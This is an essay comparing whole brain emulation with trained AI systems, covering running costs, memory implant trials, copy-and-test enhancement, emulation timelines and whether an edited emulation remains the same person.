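If an AI and an emulation benefit equally from better hardware, the ratio between their prices stays the same. An AI that does a job for a thousandth of an emulation's price will still do so after chips become ten times cheaper. If better algorithms then double the AI's efficiency every year while the emulation's software stays the same, the ratio grows by another factor of about a thousand in a decade.

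### Why nobody can simply plug in more memory

A computer stores each file at an address, and a program can use that address to read the file without disturbing anything else. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no such addresses. It stores a memory as a pattern of stronger and weaker synapses, and each synapse is part of many memories.

A simple model that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982 illustrates the difficulty. Each neuron is either on or off, and a memory is a particular combination of on and off neurons. The network stores a memory by strengthening connections between neurons in the same state and weakening connections between neurons in different states. If part of the combination appears later, these connections push the other neurons towards their stored states.

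A network of 1,000 such neurons has 499,500 connections, and every new memory changes all of them. It can hold about 138 random memories before recall breaks down. Another 1,000 neurons would raise the limit to about 276, but only once they were connected to the first 1,000. Until then, the rest of the network couldn't use them. The old memories also don't include an on or off state for the new neurons.

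Extra memory chips would give an emulation room for more synapses, but the emulated brain would still have to learn to use them. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, first holds a new memory as a brief pattern of activity. Repeated reactivation strengthens synapses and, through exchanges between the hippocampus and the cortex, gradually turns the pattern into a long-term memory.

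External storage is the easiest kind of memory to add to an emulation. An emulation could search a database of any size and read the results on a simulated screen, but it would still read at human speed in subjective time. Reading the million tokens that a leading language model can hold in its context would take it 52 subjective hours. If the emulation ran 1,000 times as fast, this would take about three minutes of real time, but it would still experience all 52 hours and forget most of the text.

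Adding emulated neurons would be closer to actually enlarging the brain. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species, and suggests that extra parallel capacity could make a mind generally more intelligent. These studies are weak evidence about enlarging an adult brain. Brain size accounts for about a tenth or less of the variation in intelligence among people, and all the brains studied grew to their size naturally, forming connections as they grew. However, adult rodents keep adding neurons to one part of the hippocampus, and these cells join the existing circuits, so a mature brain can integrate new neurons at least in small numbers.

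Sotala also describes an "exocortex", an idea he developed with Harri Valpola. This implant would connect to a person's brain and take over functions of the cortex gradually, so that the brain has time to adapt. It would be easier to try in an emulation, where the exocortex would be more software, no surgery would be needed, and the operator could undo a failed attempt by restoring a backup. But the exocortex would have to learn in a way that suits the cortex, and no one has built a device that does.

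### What memory implants have achieved

The closest existing device is the hippocampal memory prosthesis. Electrodes record neurons firing in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. A mathematical model predicts how CA1, the next region along, should respond, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 to match. Theodore Berger's group first tested the prosthesis in rats after chemically damaging the link between the two regions. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, a rat succeeded at a memory task more than 90% of the time with a chip bridging the gap and less than 50% of the time without it.

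The human trials recruited people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that short-term memory improved by 35% to 37% over baseline, in only eight patients. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, says that researchers have yet to establish how general the effect is. It also notes that high-frequency stimulation often worsens memory when it doesn't respond to the brain's own activity.

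A later, larger analysis, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), studied 25 patients. Each saw a series of pictures, some during stimulation, and at least 15 minutes later had to recognise them among others. The table shows the share of pictures they recognised.

| Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
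|---|---|---|---|
| No history of head injury (11) | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder head injuries (7) | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury (7) | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The gain was about ten percentage points in every group. The content of the stimulation seems to matter, not just the current, because the wrong pattern didn't produce the gain. However, the averages somewhat overstate the benefit. The team excluded pictures of buildings, one of five categories, from part of the analysis because stimulation consistently made patients worse at remembering them.

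Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to improve memory for particular categories of picture, such as animals or tools. They recorded 14 patients' neurons while the patients memorised pictures, and derived a fixed four-second pattern for each category. They then stimulated the brain with that pattern while the patient looked at new pictures from the same category. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed in 37.9%, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. The team acknowledges that its patterns were not very accurate.

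These devices helped patients' own synapses store memories rather than storing memories themselves, and patients with poor memory tended to benefit most. A different implant, in the thalamus, improved recall. *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (2026) reports that five people with brain injuries recalled 45.9% more about their own lives on average. They recalled more from both before and after the injury, so the stimulation must have made existing memories easier to reach.

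In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), stimulation patterns from trained rats improved the performance of rats without the same training. This suggests that different brains share part of their neural code, which would make it easier to build add-ons that work across emulations. But the patterns helped the rats retain information in a simple task, and did not transfer memories from one rat to another.

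Koene draws a different lesson from this work. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he called Berger's prosthesis a proof of principle for emulation. A researcher treats a piece of brain as a black box, records its inputs and outputs, and finds a function that converts the inputs into the outputs. The trials support the claim that a machine can stand in for a small piece of brain, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine can make the brain's memory larger.

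### Growing old at high speed

More memory might not keep a mind adaptable. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that minds become less adaptable as they gain experience, even if nothing in the body decays. He compares them to large programs, which get harder to change as programmers adapt them to one task after another. An emulation that ran 1,000 times as fast as a person would go through a century of experience in about 37 days, so if Hanson is right, it would become less adaptable just as quickly.

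The usual answer is to restart the emulation from an earlier copy. Sotala describes a version that Carl Shulman proposed for ordinary tiredness, in which the operator saves an emulation while it is rested and motivated, runs it until it tires, then deletes it and restarts the saved copy. This works well for jobs that fit into one shift. On longer projects, each fresh copy would know only what its predecessor had written down. Restarting from a younger self would also cure inflexibility, but the emulation would lose decades of learning.

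Nobody knows how much of the human decline comes from experience and how much from ageing tissue, which an emulation would not have to reproduce. Artificial networks can have a similar problem, as some learn less well after training on a long series of tasks. Their developers can train a new network on the old data, whereas starting an emulation over would mean having it relive a childhood.

### Improving a mind by copying and testing it

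Engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, and Sotala notes that the AI might be able to read its own design documents. An emulated person would have no such documents, and might be created before anyone understood the brain. The emulation could still imitate known interventions, for example by altering its simulated neurons to mimic the effects of a drug or an operation.

Shulman proposes a way to go beyond this without understanding how an emulation works. An operator makes thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, changes each one differently, and tests the copies over a long period. The operator then deletes those whose changes did harm or had no effect, and starts another round from the best one.

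Making random changes to many copies and keeping the best one can achieve only so much. Suppose 1,000 copies each receive a random change, and the effects on some ability follow a bell curve centred on zero. The best copy will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the original. With a million copies, this rises only to about 4.9. If most changes do harm, as Koene fears, the centre of the curve lies below zero. If it lies three standard deviations below, the best of 1,000 copies will on average beat the original by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

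Errors in testing make this worse. If a test's random error is as large as the spread of the real effects, the top-scoring copy in the last example will on average be 0.7 standard deviations worse than the original. Retesting the leading copies would catch many such mistakes, but some damage, such as a slow change in character, could take years of the copy's own time to appear.

The method also needs a great deal of hardware. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, running a thousand copies at once would take 20 million, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the start of 2026. And if emulations are people, the operator would be creating thousands of them, damaging most and deleting nearly all. Some people might volunteer for this, and Shulman suggests that an emulation may accept deletion if other copies of it survive, but a damaged copy might no longer agree.

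An emulation would benefit from copying itself as much as an AI would. Shulman notes that one emulation could study a subject at high speed and then divide into many copies that all know it.

### What training gives an AI

When Sotala wrote in 2012, it was natural to imagine an AI as a program with readable parts. The leading systems of 2026 are trained networks with hundreds of billions of weights or more, and neither their developers nor the models themselves can identify what most of those weights do. A language model looking at its own weights would be in much the same position as a person looking at a list of their synapses. Sotala did allow that improving any mind could be slow and difficult if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it.

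Opacity has not stopped AI from improving, however, because developers train new models instead of editing the weights by hand. For each new model, they change the data or the training procedure, which is a fairly short program. Training measures the model's error, calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves all the weights a little in the better direction. The calculation takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the model once. Getting the same information about an emulation by changing one synapse at a time would take 10^14 separate runs.

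In principle, engineers could use similar mathematics on an emulation. Researchers already train small networks of spiking neurons this way, using approximations to handle the sudden jumps that spikes produce. The engineers would first have to choose a score to improve, and a change that raised it might also disturb memories and habits that depend on the same synapses, as further training sometimes disturbs a language model's other abilities. A company can weigh that defect in a language model against the gain, but similar damage to an emulated person could destroy their marriage or their conscience.

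An AI developer can also change the design and train again from random weights. A brain's design comes from genes and development, and its contents come from one particular life. Nobody could repeat that life in a better brain and be sure of getting the same person.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, might reduce the computation an emulation needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* cites a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain's useful work, up to a thousand times less than the paper's own figure for a detailed emulation. A distilled copy might close some of that gap.

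The difficulty is getting enough examples to learn from. A person who talked without pause for 16 hours a day would produce about 70 million tokens in a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, roughly 200,000 times as many. Recordings of the emulation's individual neurons would be far richer than its speech, and according to the essay, they might be enough to copy how someone behaves over the next few seconds. The essay presents copying how someone's beliefs and memories would develop over years as much less certain. That might require running the full emulation for years to produce the examples.

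### Which would come first

The expected timing of brain emulation makes parity with AI look unlikely. Max Schons, one of the leaders of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gave a rough forecast in an article quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. In his 2014 interview, Koene estimated that the first fruit fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 at the earliest, and today's fly models still can't learn.

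AI able to do most human intellectual work could speed this up, but it would have to exist first. The essay estimates how long the remaining steps would take with such help:

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Every mistake means another scan |
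| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps in making an emulation mostly have to happen in order. The essay gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than a year as a more realistic one. Scanning a brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers, and scanning it in three months would take four times as many. If training a new AI model takes three months, AI could go through four generations in the year it takes to make the first emulation.

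Emulation research might even speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one, and that AI companies will use what they learn. The essay on the AI transition calls this effect small and estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI by about a day. The disagreement is partly about whether AI developers, who have made most of their recent progress without copying the brain, can still learn anything from it.

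If emulations did come first, parity might not last, because a large enough lead could let them build an AI that improves faster than they do. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, Shulman asks what a million brilliant emulations could do at a thousand times human speed. Each would have 83 years to work in a month of clock time. Shulman thinks they could use that time to design a superhuman AI, and they would have working brains to study as they went.

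### What each would cost to run

At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation runs at one to five times human speed, each hour of its thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000. The essay puts the cost of a senior professional at about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the original person. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

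These figures are rough and were worked out with help from a language model. By the essay's estimate, an emulation needs three to five petabytes, which would fill the memory of 37,500 to 62,500 H100s, so 20,000 may be too few. However, the simple spiking network in the worked example would cost only $200 per hour of thinking, assuming about a tenth as much data, no learning, and 40 times human speed.

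The table compares the cost of a 2,000-word memo, assuming a person or an emulation spends three hours on it. The AI price is $40 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode.

| Writer | Cost of the memo |
|---|---|
| Language model, 3,000 tokens | $0.12 |
| Language model that first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.92 |
| Senior professional | $600 |
| Emulation, simple spiking network | $600 |
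| Emulation, detailed and able to learn | $24,000–$120,000 |

Even the cheapest emulation costs hundreds of times as much as the AI. This comparison assumes that the memos are equally good. If a job needs a particular person's memories or judgement, or people insist on a human, an emulation would not have to compete with an AI on price.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much more efficient emulations could become. Hanson expected engineers to simplify the first emulations, checking after each change that the mind stayed sane, and to gain several orders of magnitude in efficiency easily. He thought further gains would then be hard to find. Yudkowsky thought such large gains implausible unless engineers understood the brain well enough to write an AI themselves. In his view, any technology that could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad could also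 make it more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably copy far more detail than they needed, so engineers could remove much of it.

Later estimates support Hanson on the early savings. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives reduces the computation by a factor of 10 to 50, and using shorter numbers halves it again. Neither change requires insight into how the brain thinks. But these changes mostly reduce arithmetic, and the emulation is then limited by the memory needed to store its synapses. Removing synapses safely would require knowing which ones matter, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to this step.

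They also expected different futures. Hanson described an economy of emulations that settles into faster but steady growth, with no single project far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky saw emulations as people running on silicon, with human drives and brains that are hard to modify. He thought they would bring "more of the same but faster" rather than an intelligence explosion. In both views, an ordinary emulation falls well short of an AI that can redesign itself, although Hanson was deliberately describing a world without such an AI.

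### Staying the same person

A faithful copy of a brain inherits its inefficiencies. Evolution was limited to slow chemical signals, and much of the brain's activity has little to do with abstract thought. AI developers can leave out both the slow signals and the unrelated activity. An emulation could try to catch up by editing itself freely, but it might no longer be the same person afterward.

Fairly small changes to the brain can affect who people are. Common antidepressants alter emotional responses, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet some patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that moment-to-moment thinking is robust, while the rules by which the brain learns are delicate. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might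 resemble its original at first and then drift away from it. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the model carries a similar risk, because it finds rules that work well, which may not be the ones human brains use.

Chalmers replies that the change could be gradual. Suppose engineers replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, but it is hard to believe that any one month's replacement killed him. Chalmers considers it reasonable to treat enhancement the same way. If a person's mind changes one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, he thinks the person survives, even if the final design is wholly different.

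The case that a person would survive enhancement is weaker than the case that they would survive replacement, because an enhanced part does not do what the old one did. Also, if survival comes in degrees and each step preserves 99% of what matters, 100 steps preserve only 37%. Chalmers doubts that survival works like this, since the same reasoning might mean that ordinary change is gradually killing everyone. Few people regard growing up as a kind of death, even though people change enormously between the ages of five and fifty.

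Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those who thought that a person consists in psychological continuity, 67% favoured survival and 22% death.

Changing slowly also takes time that a competitor may not need. If an emulation makes 100 changes and lives with each for a subjective year to see its effects, the process takes 20 years at five times human speed, or 37 days at 1,000 times. An emulation's ability to improve safely and still keep up may therefore depend on how fast it can run.

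AI has a milder form of the same problem. Sotala points out that any mind that alters its own motives may become worse at pursuing its original goals, or may delude itself that it has achieved them. An AI could try to prove in advance that a change leaves its goals intact, or test modified copies. But its developers can also replace a model with one that does the job better, and they don't need the new model to be the same individual. A person who becomes an emulation to survive can't accept being replaced.

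An emulated person could keep a backup of the original and let an edited copy compete. Or they could leave their own mind unchanged and direct AI systems that improve themselves. This second approach would preserve the person and might give them considerable influence. But the improvement would be in the AI, and someone with an ordinary brain could direct the same systems, though more slowly.
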